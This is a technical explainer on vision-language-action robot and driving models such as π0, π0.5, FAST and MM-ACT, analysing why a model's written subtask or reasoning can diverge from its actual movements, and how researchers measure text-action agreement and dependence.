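# How separate language and action modules let a robot's words and movements diverge

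## One model with two outputs, text and motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a car. Its builders usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the name to RT-2, a 2023 model that expressed robot actions as if they were pieces of text.

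Many later VLAs have two outputs. A language model inside the system produces a sentence such as "pick up the plate", and a smaller network attached to it produces the motor commands. The sentence often describes the robot's movement well enough, but it may not, even though an observer will naturally take it as an announcement of what the arm is about to do. How much the sentence tells an observer about the movement depends on where the second network gets its input, how training that network changes the language model, and which examples the builders include in the training data.

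### Hidden states, words and actions

The backbone of a VLA is its pretrained vision-language model, a transformer like those behind present-day chatbots. It processes a sequence of tokens, each of which may be a fragment of a word or a small patch of a camera image. The backbone turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Any information the model has extracted about the scene so far, such as the presence of a plate to the left of the sink, must be encoded in the hidden states.

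Positions exchange information through attention. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state. It compares one position's query with the keys of the others, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and gives that position the weighted average of the values. If an image patch has weight 0.9 and a word has weight 0.1, the result is 90% the patch's value and 10% the word's. A mask determines which positions can read which others. Even when the mask lets a position read a word, the weight on that word depends on what the model learned in training and may be close to zero.

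The model generates text with its language head, the last layer, which turns the final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token based on these scores, appends it to the sequence, and repeats the process for the next token.

Motors need continuous values, such as joint angles, many times per second. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a design from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that many later systems resemble. The model predicts an action chunk, a sequence of 50 future actions, all at once. At the model's top rate of 50 commands per second, a chunk covers one second of motion. The chunk comes from an action expert, a set of 300 million parameters separate from the 3-billion-parameter backbone. The expert has its own positions in the sequence, one for each action, and in the attention layers these positions attend to the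 backbone's keys and values as well as their own.

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) shows an attention layout for this family of models in which action positions attend to backbone positions, but backbone positions never attend to action positions. The language head therefore has no access to the movement that the action expert is computing. No step checks the sentence against the movement either, so any match between them comes from the information the action expert gets from the backbone and how each part was trained to use it.

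### How noise becomes a movement

The action expert in π0 generates a chunk of actions by flow matching. This method trains a network to predict the velocity that carries random noise to a valid action.

Let the correct action *a* be 0.6, say a sideways movement of the gripper, and let the random starting value ω be −1.0. Flow matching draws a straight line between them,

x(τ) = τa + (1 − τ)ω,

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action). The derivative with respect to τ is a − ω, here 0.6 − (−1.0) = 1.6. During training the builders know both ends of the line. They pick a random τ, give the network the point x(τ) along with the images and the instruction, and penalise the squared difference between its output and 1.6.

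At run time the network starts from fresh noise and has to infer the velocity from the camera images and the text, without being given the 0.6. If the scene makes clear that the action should be 0.6, the right velocity at any point x is (0.6 − x)/(1 − τ). At the start, x is −1 and τ is 0, so the velocity is 1.6. π0 takes ten steps of size 0.1, so the first step adds 0.16 and brings the value to −0.84. The velocity there is 1.44/0.9, which is again 1.6, and after ten steps the value is 0.6. A real chunk has hundreds of such numbers, all updated together, and the predicted velocity is only approximately right, but the procedure is the same.

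Black and colleagues write the target with the opposite sign, as noise minus action, in the π0 paper. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, and Driess and colleagues do the same. Taken literally, this conflicts with the sampling rule in the π0 paper, which adds the predicted velocity as τ goes from 0 to 1. With a velocity of −1.6, the example would end at −2.6. To make the target and the rule consistent, one has to reverse the target's sign or subtract the velocity at each step. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo, gives the target as action minus noise.

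The model uses flow matching rather than predicting 0.6 directly because a scene often allows more than one good action. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left (0.6) and half on the right (−0.6). A network that minimises squared error on the action itself predicts the average, 0, and drives the gripper into the obstacle. Flow matching ends near 0.6 from some starting values and near −0.6 from others. The same images, instruction and written sentence can therefore produce different movements, depending on the noise drawn.

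### Why one sentence can accompany different movements

A bigger reason than noise for the robot's words and movements to diverge is that a sentence only coarsely summarizes the model's state. The language head maps a continuous hidden state to one item from a finite vocabulary, so many states must produce the same word, and a reader can't tell from the word which of those states the model was in.

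A toy model with two hidden numbers, h₁ and h₂, illustrates this. The language head prints "left" if h₁ is positive and "right" if it is negative. The action module uses only h₂ and moves the gripper sideways by that amount, left if h₂ is positive and right if it is negative.

| h₁ | h₂ | Word | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | left | 0.6 to the left |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | left | 0.6 to the right |
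| −0.3 | 0.6 | right | 0.6 to the left |
| −0.8 | −0.6 | right | 0.6 to the right |

The word "left" appears with movements in both directions, and the same movement appears with both words. Someone who reads "left" learns the sign of h₁ but, unless h₁ and h₂ are related, nothing about where the gripper will go. The word also doesn't show how large h₁ is. If the head gives "left" a score of h₁ and "right" a score of −h₁ and turns these into probabilities in the usual way, the model prints "left" in both of the first two rows, but the word's probability is about 86 per cent in the first and 60 per cent in the second.

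Real backbones are less neatly divided than the toy case, and a direction that matters for the words may also matter for the motion. But the two modules still take different inputs from the network. The language head uses the last hidden state at the position where the next word goes. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, the action expert in Alpamayo reads stored keys and values for the whole sequence at every layer, so it has access to much that the head never uses. The toy case shows that words and motion can diverge as a result, but not how often they do.

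Much of the looseness between text and motion is harmless. The robots that Black and colleagues used for π0.5 take 18 or 19 numbers per command, so fifty commands contain at least 900 numbers, more than a four-word sentence can specify. "Pick up the plate" doesn't say whether the gripper should approach from the left or the right, and either approach fits the instruction. But if the arm goes to the cup, the motion contradicts the text. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from driving, sorting the outputs of a model called ORION by the command in its text. At speeds of 2 to 4 metres per second, the text called for acceleration in 1,429 cases. The car accelerated in 1,357 of them, held its speed in 41 and slowed down in 31. The cases in which it slowed down clearly contradict the text.

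### Where the text enters the computation

Builders have connected text and motion in several ways, and the choice limits what the text could possibly do to the movement.

In some models, the text is not an input to the action. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) gives the example of OneVL, a driving model that computes its trajectory from internal tokens generated before the text. Deleting or replacing the written explanation would therefore not change the car's path. One reason to build a model this way is speed. A language model writes one token after another, so a robot that has to wait for a paragraph before each chunk of actions is slow. *TacitVLA* (2026) asks, for this reason, whether the action has to condition on the current text or whether learning to generate the text is enough. If learning is enough, the text helps by shaping the model's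 weights during training. That may well make for a better robot, but the text it generates at a given moment still wouldn't affect how it moves at that moment.

In some other models, the action module reads the text along with other inputs. π0.5 first writes a subtask, and its action expert then computes the action chunk from the images, the robot's state and that subtask. Alpamayo writes a sentence that links a driving decision to its cause, and its action expert reads the stored keys and values of the camera images, the car's recent motion, the prompt and the sentence. ORION's planner, by contrast, produces the trajectory from the embedding of a single planning token and does not read the emitted text itself, according to Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

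The text can affect the action but have too little weight to change its direction. For example, the toy model could have a connection from word to movement, so that the gripper moves left by h₂ + 0.1 if the word is "left" and by h₂ − 0.1 if it is "right". With h₂ at 0.6, the gripper moves 0.7 to the left after the word "left" and 0.5 to the left after the word "right". An arrow from text to action would be accurate in a diagram of this model, even though the word here changes only how far left the gripper moves.

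How much the text affects the motion has to be measured for each model, and experiments can disagree. Two experiments tested Alpamayo-1.5, which has a connection from text to action. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that texts prescribing emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene left the model's trajectories almost unchanged, and concludes that the model produces its reasoning alongside the trajectory rather than using it to determine the trajectory. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserting a sentence about a pedestrian or a car made the model brake on an empty road.

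Finally, text and action can form one token sequence, in which a single language head produces the words and then the movement, encoded as discrete tokens. RT-2 and the open model OpenVLA output their actions as tokens, and the driving model AutoVLA writes its reasoning before choosing action tokens from a codebook. The words are then part of the context for each action token. Removing the separate action module doesn't guarantee that the movement will match the words, because the images are also in the context and the model may give them more weight. The model still predicts an action from the images, instruction and text, as a separate action expert does when it reads the text. *Do What You Say* (2025) studies robot policies that generate a written plan and then the actions as tokens, and attributes most task failures to action generation that did not carry out the plan.

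A diagram of the model's connections can rule out an influence between text and motion, but it can't establish that an influence is strong or that it depends on what the words mean.

### Following, agreement and dependence

Three quantities are easy to run together here, partly because all of them sound like "the robot does what the words say".

Language following is how often the robot does what the human's instruction says. Black and colleagues, in the π0.5 paper, measure it as the share of trials in which the robot selects the object named in the command, and they count separately whether it then puts the object in the right place. Driess and colleagues explain that language following needs its own test because a kitchen counter offers many sensible things to do, and a policy can look competent by doing one of them based on the images alone. In one of their trials, the instruction was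 to put a spoon in the bin, and π0 picked up a piece of trash. This is a failure to follow the human's instruction, and it doesn't involve any text written by the model.

Text-action agreement is how often the movement matches what the model wrote. Nguyen and colleagues estimate it for driving by classifying both the text and the motion as accelerate, maintain or decelerate, with some allowance for vague phrases, and counting how often the classes overlap. A robot can show text-action agreement without following the person's instruction, or follow the instruction without agreement. Suppose a person asks for the cup and the model writes "pick up the plate". Taking the plate would match the text but disobey the person, while taking the cup would obey the person and make the text false.

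Text dependence is how much the movement changes when someone changes the meaning of the model's text and holds everything else fixed. Measuring it requires changing the text directly, so Manalu and colleagues let a model write its text, replace that text with an edited version, and compute the trajectory again from the same images. They then measure the distance between the new trajectory and the original. Because a network may react to any change of wording, they also feed in a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtract the shift it causes. In a hypothetical case where reversing the decision in the text moves the path by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, they would attribute 0.2 metres to the change in meaning.

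Agreement is the easiest quantity to misread, because it can be high while dependence is zero. Both outputs come from the same images, so a red light in the picture can cause the words "stop for the red light" and separately cause the braking, just as a drop in pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. In the first version of the toy model, the movement ignores the word. If h₁ and h₂ have the same sign in every familiar scene, only the first and last rows of the table occur, and agreement is 100 per cent. But if we overwrite "left" with "right" in the first row, the gripper still moves 0.6 to the left.

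In those scenes, it hardly matters to the observer whether the word caused the movement, because the word was right every time. But the agreement lasts only as long as the correlation behind it. An unfamiliar kitchen may put the model into the state of the second row, and the score from familiar kitchens doesn't predict that. A person also can't correct the movement by correcting the sentence. Nguyen and colleagues found this separation in a real system. Of the three driving models they tested, ORION had the highest agreement, yet when they scrambled the words of a text that made it brake, the effect on its path stayed about the same.

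A low dependence score can also be misleading, because a strong visual signal can mask a real contribution from the text, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. If a lorry blocks the road, for example, stopping may be the only reasonable output regardless of the text. A large response to an edited text proves little unless the movement changes in the direction that the new meaning calls for.

Most published evaluations don't measure the link between the two outputs. Manalu and colleagues observe that existing tests of driving models separately compare the text with reference answers and the trajectory with a recorded drive. In robot manipulation, Black and colleagues report task performance and language following for π0.5, and Driess and colleagues report the same for knowledge insulation, a method for protecting the backbone from the action expert's training signal.

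A following rate is useful, but it cannot replace the other two rates. A robot that writes a subtask before it moves could end up with the requested object in 81 per cent of trials in several ways. It may name the right object in 90 per cent of trials and carry out what it wrote in 90 per cent of those. It may name the right object in only 81 per cent of trials but always do what it wrote, so that its text correctly predicts its movement even when it picks the wrong object. Or it may name the right object every time but reach for something else in 19 per cent of trials.

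## Why π0 moved motion out of the token stream

The simplest way to get movement out of a language model is to treat it as another kind of text. *RT-2* (2023) divides the range of each movement dimension into 256 equal bins and reserves 256 tokens to represent them, so a command to the robot becomes a short string of numbers. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a project that pooled recordings from 22 robots, gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". *OpenVLA* (2024) uses the same scheme, but its language model had only 100 spare tokens, so it overwrites the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary, which stood for rare fragments of text, with tokens for small robot movements.

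In RT-2 and OpenVLA, words and movements come from the same language head, but neither model outputs a sentence alongside a movement. When RT-2 receives a robot task, its decoder can choose only action tokens, and it can use ordinary words only when answering questions about pictures. RT-2's training mix still included web data, so the model continued to be trained on words. OpenVLA's training loss counts only action tokens.

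### What binning costs

If a movement dimension is scaled to run from −1 to 1 and divided into 256 bins, each bin is 2/256, or about 0.0078, wide. The value 0.6 is 1.6 above the bottom of the range, or 204.8 bin widths, so it falls in bin 204, counting from zero. If the software converts the token back to the centre of its bin, the robot receives 0.598. The error is at most half a bin, about 0.004, which is accurate enough for picking up a block but perhaps not for threading a needle.

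The number of tokens is a bigger problem. A chunk of H time steps in d dimensions takes H × d tokens. One second of motion takes 35 tokens for an arm with 7 dimensions and 5 commands per second, but 700 for a two-armed shirt-folding robot with 14 dimensions and 50 commands per second. The model has to generate these tokens one after another.

*FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) showed that binned tokens are also poor training data when commands come quickly. Suppose the gripper moves smoothly from 0 to 0.6 in one second. At 5 commands per second, neighbouring values are 0.12 apart, or about 15 bins. At 50 commands per second, they are one or two bins apart, and a network that repeats the previous token is nearly right every time. To isolate the effect, Pertsch and colleagues trained a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four given points, changing only the number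 of samples along the curve, from 25 to 800. The error was low for coarse sampling and rose steeply as the samples got denser, until the network copied its first value. On real robots, policies trained on binned tokens made no progress at clearing a table at 20 commands per second or folding shirts at 50.

This failure may also affect how the model uses language, though the experiment didn't test that. If the model can achieve a low loss from the previous action token alone, training does little to make it use the images, the instruction or any sentence it has written.

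### How FAST compresses a chunk

Pertsch and colleagues address this by compressing the chunk before it reaches the language model. Their tokenizer, FAST, first scales each dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data map to −1 and 1. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses. The transform represents a series of values by how much of each cosine wave, from slow to fast, it contains. A smooth movement consists mostly of slow waves, so most of these amounts are close to zero.

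For example, if one joint's values over four steps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the transform with the usual normalisation gives 0.60, −0.32, 0.00 and 0.02. FAST multiplies these by 10 and rounds them to 6, −3, 0 and 0. To decode, it divides by 10 and inverts the transform, which returns 0.10, 0.22, 0.38 and 0.50. Only the rounding loses information, and here it changed two of the values by 0.02.

The tokenizer then combines the whole numbers from all joints into one list, starting with those for the slowest waves. If a second joint yields 4, 0, 0 and 0, the combined list is 6, 4, −3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The last step is byte-pair encoding, which chatbots' tokenizers use to merge frequent letter combinations into single tokens. A run of five zeros is probably common enough to get its own token, which would shrink the list from eight numbers to four tokens. Pertsch and colleagues put the slow waves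 first because the robot's behaviour was more stable when the model generated the overall shape of the movement before its details.

Their counts for one-second chunks show how much this saves:

| Dataset | Dimensions | Commands per second | Tokens with binning | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Table clearing | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
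| Shirt folding | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

Binning needs more tokens as the command rate rises, while FAST levels off at roughly 30 tokens per arm because sampling the same movement faster adds hardly any information.

π0-FAST is the π0 backbone trained to write these tokens, with no action expert. Pertsch and colleagues trained it on the same mixture of robot data as π0. It matched π0's performance, laundry folding included, with a fifth of the GPU hours. On table-top tasks with the DROID robot it also followed instructions more closely than π0, which often ignored them. Tokens were therefore no dead end for dexterous work, and others have kept improving them. *FASTer* (2025) replaces the fixed cosine waves with a learned codebook and generates tokens in blocks. *ActionPiece* (2026) trains its tokenizer to preserve the physical ordering of movements.

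### Three quarters of a second per chunk

π0-FAST is slower than π0 at run time. Pertsch and colleagues measured about 750 milliseconds to generate a one-second chunk on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, while π0 typically needs less than 100. They give two reasons. π0-FAST has to generate 30 to 60 tokens in sequence, whereas π0 takes ten flow-matching steps. Each token also requires a pass through a 2-billion-parameter language model, whereas each flow step runs only the much smaller action expert.

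Dividing 750 milliseconds by 30 to 60 tokens gives roughly 12 to 25 milliseconds per token. At that pace, the 700 binned tokens for one second of shirt folding would take about 9 to 18 seconds to generate.

Driess and colleagues report that token-writing models like π0-FAST can compute a new chunk of actions from fresh camera images at about 1.3 Hz, compared with 10 Hz for π0. Both models can still supply 50 motor commands per second. In the π0 paper, Black and colleagues start a new computation every half second on robots that take 50 commands per second, after 25 of the 50 actions in the chunk. A model that needs about three quarters of a second per chunk can't keep to that schedule, so the robot has to follow the old chunk for longer or wait.

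The delay slowed evaluations, but Pertsch and colleagues did not find that it hurt success on their tasks, in which the robot stayed in one place and the objects mostly stayed still. They left open whether standard speed-ups for language models would close the speed gap. Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), the company's own account of these designs, compares writing movements as tokens to controlling an arm by naming the muscles that should contract.

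The company built π0 to avoid binning. π0-FAST's delay wasn't the reason, because π0 came out in October 2024 and FAST followed in January 2025. FAST fixed much of what was wrong with binning, but not its slow speed.

### Inside π0

π0's backbone is PaliGemma, an open vision-language model, to which Black and colleagues added the action expert with random initial weights. They describe the result as a single transformer with two sets of weights. Image patches and the words of the command pass through PaliGemma's weights, while the robot's joint state and the noisy actions pass through the expert's. Both sets have 18 layers, but the backbone's hidden states contain 2,048 numbers and the expert's only 1,024, and the expert's internal feedforward layers are a quarter as wide. The expert has to run ten times per chunk, so Black and colleagues made it small.

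The two sets of weights meet only in the attention layers. Each has its own query, key and value projections, but Driess and colleagues note that these produce outputs of the same size. One set projects the 1,024 numbers at an action position to a query of 256 numbers, and the other projects the 2,048 numbers for a word in the command to a key of 256 numbers. The model can compare the query and key because they are the same size, even though the two networks have different widths.

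The attention mask divides the sequence into three blocks, and within each block every position can read every other:

| Position that reads | Images and command | Robot state | Noisy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and command | yes | no | no |
| Robot state | yes | yes | no |
| Noisy actions | yes | yes | yes |

Black and colleagues blocked attention in the upper right of this table to keep the backbone's inputs similar to PaliGemma's training data, which contained no robot states or actions. This also saves time, because the images, command and state don't change during denoising and none of them attends to the actions, so the model computes their keys and values once and reuses them at each step. On the RTX 4090, with three cameras, encoding the images takes 14 milliseconds, processing the images, command and state takes 32, and all ten steps of the action expert take 27, for a total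 of 73.

The words of the command enter the movement through one fixed set of stored keys and values, which all ten denoising steps consult. The early steps depend on the words more than the late ones. At the start of denoising, the action positions hold pure noise, so the network can use only the images, the command and the robot's state. Near the end, the positions hold an almost finished movement, which the network could clean up with little help from the words. Black and colleagues skew the training towards the early, noisy stages for a related reason. They expected predicting the average action for a given observation to be the hard part. Under the distribution they chose, about 65 per cent of training examples fall in the noisier half.

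π0 receives language but does not produce any. Its sequence has places for images, a command, a joint state and 50 actions, but none for text that the model writes.

### A language head without a job

Black and colleagues trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of their own robot recordings, from 7 robot configurations and 68 tasks, plus open robot datasets that made up 9.1 per cent of the mixture. The recordings include task names and text labels for segments of about two seconds. This text serves only as input, and the flow-matching loss does not measure text output, so it does nothing to maintain PaliGemma's ability to write.

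The action expert's loss still changes the backbone. Training works backwards from the error to compute how a small change in each weight would have reduced it. The action positions read the backbone's keys and values, so the error depends on the weights that produced them and on the weights in earlier layers. The expert's training signal therefore pushes the backbone toward keys and values that lead to better movements, regardless of the effect on the words.

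A model with two weights shows how this can turn a correct word into a wrong one. Let the backbone's hidden state be a single number, w = 0.2. The language head prints "left" if w is positive and "right" if it is negative. The action expert multiplies w by its own weight, v, and moves the gripper that far to the left. The expert is new, so v starts at a random value, say −1, and the gripper moves 0.2 to the right. The correct movement is 0.4 to the left, so at this point the model prints the correct word but moves the gripper the wrong way.

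With a plain squared error on the movement, (vw − 0.4)², the gradient for w is 2v(vw − 0.4) = 1.2, and for v it is 2w(vw − 0.4) = −0.24. One training step with a step size of 0.25 changes w to −0.1 and v to −0.94. The gripper's movement improves to about 0.09 to the left, but the word flips to "right". Changing v alone could have reduced the error just as well, but training adjusts both weights, and no term in the loss penalized the change in w.

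In π0 the separation goes a little further than in this example, because the expert never uses the final hidden states that feed the language head. Each layer computes its keys and values from the hidden states that enter it, and Black and colleagues take only the outputs at the 50 action positions. The flow loss therefore does not directly train the last computations before a word, but it still changes the earlier layers that feed them.

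After such training, the language head might still caption a picture tolerably, since much of the backbone's knowledge could survive, or it might print nonsense. Only testing could show which, and Black and colleagues scored only what the robot did. Driess and colleagues later found that a π0 retrained on their data had trouble following instructions, which they attribute to the action expert's gradients, but that finding concerns the instructions the model receives, not the text it produces. If someone had π0 write a sentence to learn its intentions, neither its training nor its evaluation would give them any reason to believe that the sentence described the movement.

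In some experiments, Black and colleagues gave π0 written subtasks from a separate vision-language model. That model broke a task such as "bus the table" into steps such as "pick up the napkin", which π0 then took as its commands. They compared this setup with one in which a human expert supplied the steps and one in which π0 got only the overall task, with ten trials per task. The human's steps improved performance significantly, and the model's steps improved it less. A smaller control model without a pretrained backbone followed language less well than π0, and detailed commands did not help it overall. They point out that this control differs from π0 in both size and pretraining, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

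In that arrangement, a bystander does get a sentence to read before each movement. The sentence predicts the movement only as well as π0 follows instructions, because π0 had no part in writing it.

### What one decoder does and does not guarantee

π0 may have given up some consistency between words and movements by moving motion out of the token stream. A model that produces both with the same head may keep them more consistent, because the same weights process both and each action token has the sentence in its context. Words and actions also share the head's output layer, although in practice action tokens use only their own part of the vocabulary.

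But consider what such a model's training rewards. The standard loss is the negative log-probability of each recorded token given the tokens before it. For an example with a sentence and a movement, it splits into two terms:

−log p(sentence | images, instruction) − log p(movement | images, instruction, sentence).

The first term rewards sentences like the annotators', and the second rewards movements like the demonstrators'. Neither compares the sentence the model would write with the movement it would make. During training, the second term uses the annotator's sentence, which normally fits the recorded movement. At run time, the model has to continue from its own sentence, which may contain kinds of errors the annotators never made.

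The second term encourages the model to use the sentence only where the sentence helps predict the action. Suppose a plate and a cup are on the table, the instruction is to tidy up, and demonstrators took each object first half the time. A model that ignores the sentence can do no better than give each object a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that uses the sentence "pick up the plate" could bring the loss close to zero. If only a plate is on the table, the image is enough to predict the choice, and both models reach the same loss. A model trained on a dataset full of such scenes could therefore produce actions that almost always match the text without depending on it.

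Neither the standard token loss nor the flow loss includes an explicit check that the movement matches the model's own sentence. That would need another term, such as a penalty for a mismatch. Training encourages the same behavior whether an action expert reads a written subtask or action tokens follow it in the sequence.

### Decoding all the action tokens at once

Several groups have tried to remove the delay while keeping the single decoder, by no longer generating tokens one at a time. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) modifies OpenVLA's network so that positions in an action chunk can attend to one another in both directions. The model can then predict many tokens in parallel and revise the uncertain ones. *LLaDA-VLA* (2025) builds on a language model that already generates text by filling in blanks. Both return to simple bins, with 7 tokens per time step, since a long chunk adds less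 delay when its tokens are predicted in parallel.

*MM-ACT* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to text, images and actions in one network. Its input is a set of camera views and an instruction, sometimes with the robot's state, followed by a block of blank tokens. A special token in front determines whether the network fills the blanks with a plan in words, a picture of the scene after the next movement, or an action chunk. For text and pictures, the network fills in every blank, keeps some of its predictions, blanks out the rest and repeats. For actions, it fills in every blank in one pass and keeps all its predictions.

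That single pass takes 0.22 seconds for a chunk of eight actions, compared with 1.06 seconds for six passes. On a simulated two-armed robot, the success rates were about the same, at 43.1 and 42.4 per cent. With chunks of sixteen actions, however, one pass succeeded 43.8 per cent of the time and six passes 56.8 per cent. A plausible reason is that a single pass predicts each action token without using the others' values, so the parts of a long movement may not fit together. Liang and colleagues chose the short chunk and the single pass for speed.

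MM-ACT uses one network, one vocabulary, one kind of loss and the same context for all three outputs, which is about as much as a design can share. Yet it generates the plan and the action chunk in separate runs. The blank block for actions follows the shared context rather than the plan the model wrote, and in deployment Liang and colleagues generate only actions. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms, one per type of output, and each compares the output with recorded data. If someone ran the model twice on the same scene, once for a plan and once for a movement, any agreement between the two would come from the common context and weights.

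Their results show how the quality of a robot's words and movements can diverge during training. They first trained the network on text without actions and tested its plans on 1,000 unfamiliar examples. GPT-4o judged 81.5 per cent of the plans consistent with a reference. They then trained mainly on actions, keeping the text loss at a weight of roughly 0.05 to 0.1, and the share fell to 68.7 per cent. Including text in the training nevertheless raised the average success rate of the movements over eight tasks from 43.1 to 46.5 per cent, although the effect on single tasks ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 12.

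Liang and colleagues attribute the worse plans to overfitting. The text loss fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and further training on the same plans then made the model worse at new scenes. If they are right, action training itself didn't damage the plans, and more varied text might have prevented the drop. The judge compared each plan with a reference plan rather than with what the robot did, so the 68.7 per cent doesn't measure how often the robot's text matched its actions.

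## How π0.5 conditions motion on a subtask it writes

π0.5, Physical Intelligence's successor to π0, writes a short subtask and uses it to compute its movements, whereas MM-ACT's plans never influence its movements. When told to put the dishes in the sink, π0.5 first writes something like "pick up the plate" and then computes an action chunk with those words among its inputs. An observer therefore has a better reason than with π0 or MM-ACT to read the subtask as a statement of what the robot will do next. The strength of that reason depends on what other inputs the action expert receives and how often the model rewrites the subtask.

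### What the factorization allows

Black and colleagues describe π0.5 as a joint probability distribution over an action chunk a and a written subtask ℓ̂, given an observation o (the camera images and the robot's joint positions) and the person's command ℓ. They split it into two factors:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

The same network computes both factors. The rightmost factor is the text stage, which turns the observation and the command into a subtask. The other is the action stage, which turns the observation and the subtask into a movement.

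The chain rule of probability would give π(a | o, ℓ, ℓ̂) for the action stage. Leaving out the command ℓ adds the assumption that it affects the movement only through the subtask ℓ̂. If someone asks for the cup and the model writes "pick up the plate", the action stage has no access to the word "cup".

The images face no such bottleneck, because o appears in both factors. The equation is therefore compatible with any degree of text dependence, including none. Suppose a plate and a cup stand on the counter, and the model writes "pick up the plate" 80 per cent of the time and "pick up the cup" 20 per cent of the time. Here are two possible action stages:

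| | Uses the text | Ignores the text |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the plate after "pick up the plate" | 95% | 78% |
| Takes the plate after "pick up the cup" | 10% | 78% |
| Takes the plate overall | 78% | 78% |
| Movement matches the text | 94% | 67% |

Both satisfy the factorization, and they take the plate equally often, so someone who recorded only which object the gripper took could not tell them apart.

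The loss that Black and colleagues print doesn't quite match their factorization. In the notation used earlier for flow matching, it is

H(text) + α ‖(ω − a) − f(x(τ), o, ℓ)‖²,

where H is the usual token loss, f is the action expert's output and α is a weight. The expert's inputs here are the noisy chunk, the observation and the original command ℓ, with no ℓ̂. Taken literally, the loss trains the movement on "put the dishes in the sink" rather than on "pick up the plate". Yet in describing the training data, Black and colleagues write that the model learns to predict actions conditioned on the subtask label.

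In the loss, ℓ most likely stands for whatever text is in the prompt, which would be the command when the model writes a subtask and the subtask when it predicts a movement. But the same description of the data also lists the high-level command among the inputs, so the action stage may have seen both during some of its training. In that case, the command could influence the movement directly rather than only through the subtask.

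### 280,000 steps without an action expert

Black and colleagues trained π0.5 in two stages. For the first 280,000 steps, the model had no action expert and learned only to predict tokens, which corresponds to setting α to zero. These tokens encoded web captions, object locations, subtasks or FAST-compressed movements. Annotators had divided recordings of longer tasks into segments and described the subtask in each. From these recordings, the model learned to draw bounding boxes around the relevant objects and then write the subtask, as well as to predict the movement.

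They then added an action expert with random weights and trained for another 80,000 steps with α = 10. They kept the token loss to preserve the model's ability to write. With a token loss of 0.5 and a squared flow error of 0.02, for example, the total would be 0.5 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.7. Raising α puts more weight on accurate movement relative to accurate text but, as in the single-decoder models, neither term compares the movement with the text.

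During the second stage of training, the model predicts each movement twice, as FAST tokens and as a continuous chunk from the action expert. The attention mask prevents each version from attending to the other, since otherwise the expert could copy the answer from the tokens. At run time, the robot executes only the expert's version.

The backbone has 280,000 steps in which to connect the word "plate" with tokens for a reach towards a plate. The expert starts untrained and learns its own connection in the last 22 per cent of the training steps. It can draw on what the backbone already encodes, but Black and colleagues didn't test whether it relies on the subtask as much as the token version does.

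One kind of data in the second stage gives a practical reason to expect some agreement between π0.5's sentences and its movements. Expert users steered a robot by choosing one subtask command after another, while an already trained low-level policy carried them out. Their commands became training examples for the text stage. A user who sees the robot fail at one command will presumably try another, so these examples should favour subtasks that the policy can execute.

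### One cycle at the sink

Suppose the robot is at a counter with four dishes on it and is told to "put the dishes in the sink". The text stage takes the command, the joint positions written as text tokens, and images from four cameras, which face forward, backward and out from each wrist. The language head then generates a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", token by token.

The action stage takes the subtask, the joint positions and images from three cameras, excluding the backward one. Its action expert uses flow matching, as in π0, to produce one second of target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the wheeled base. Simple controllers track these targets without a separate trajectory planner or collision detector, so no later component could detect a movement that contradicts the subtask.

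The robot then takes new images and computes a new chunk. Black and colleagues say in their introduction that the model predicts a subtask at each step of inference, but when they compare π0.5 with earlier work, they explain that the text stage runs less often than the action stage. Several chunks can therefore share one sentence. When the text stage runs again, if all has gone well, it writes that the plate should go into the sink. In tests in real homes, tasks of this kind took about two to five minutes, or well over a hundred one-second chunks.

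### Where the sentence and the movement can part

The robot's words and movements could diverge most directly through the images. The action expert attends to the images as well as the words, so it may have learned to predict a familiar reach from the picture alone. The model could then write "pick up the cup" and still take the plate. The architecture permits this error, but Black and colleagues report no test that would show how often π0.5 makes it.

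A sentence can also become outdated. Suppose the text stage runs every four seconds and the gripper closes on the plate after two and a half. The subtask remains "pick up the plate" for another second and a half, although the gripper already holds the plate. During that time, the expert might hold the arm still, or it might start moving towards the sink because that is what the demonstrators did next. If the arm moved, an observer would see a mismatch, even though the sentence was right when the model wrote it. Anyone measuring text-action agreement for π0.5 has to decide how to count such chunks.

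The robot's words and movements can also diverge because the two stages receive different camera images. If a cup stands on a table behind the robot, the text stage can detect it in the backward image and write "pick up the cup". The action stage has only the forward and wrist images, which may not show the cup. The subtask is then its only evidence that the cup exists, and the words don't say where it is. The robot may turn its base around or reach for the nearest dish in view. This is an inference from the camera layout, since Black and colleagues don't report how the robot behaved in such cases.

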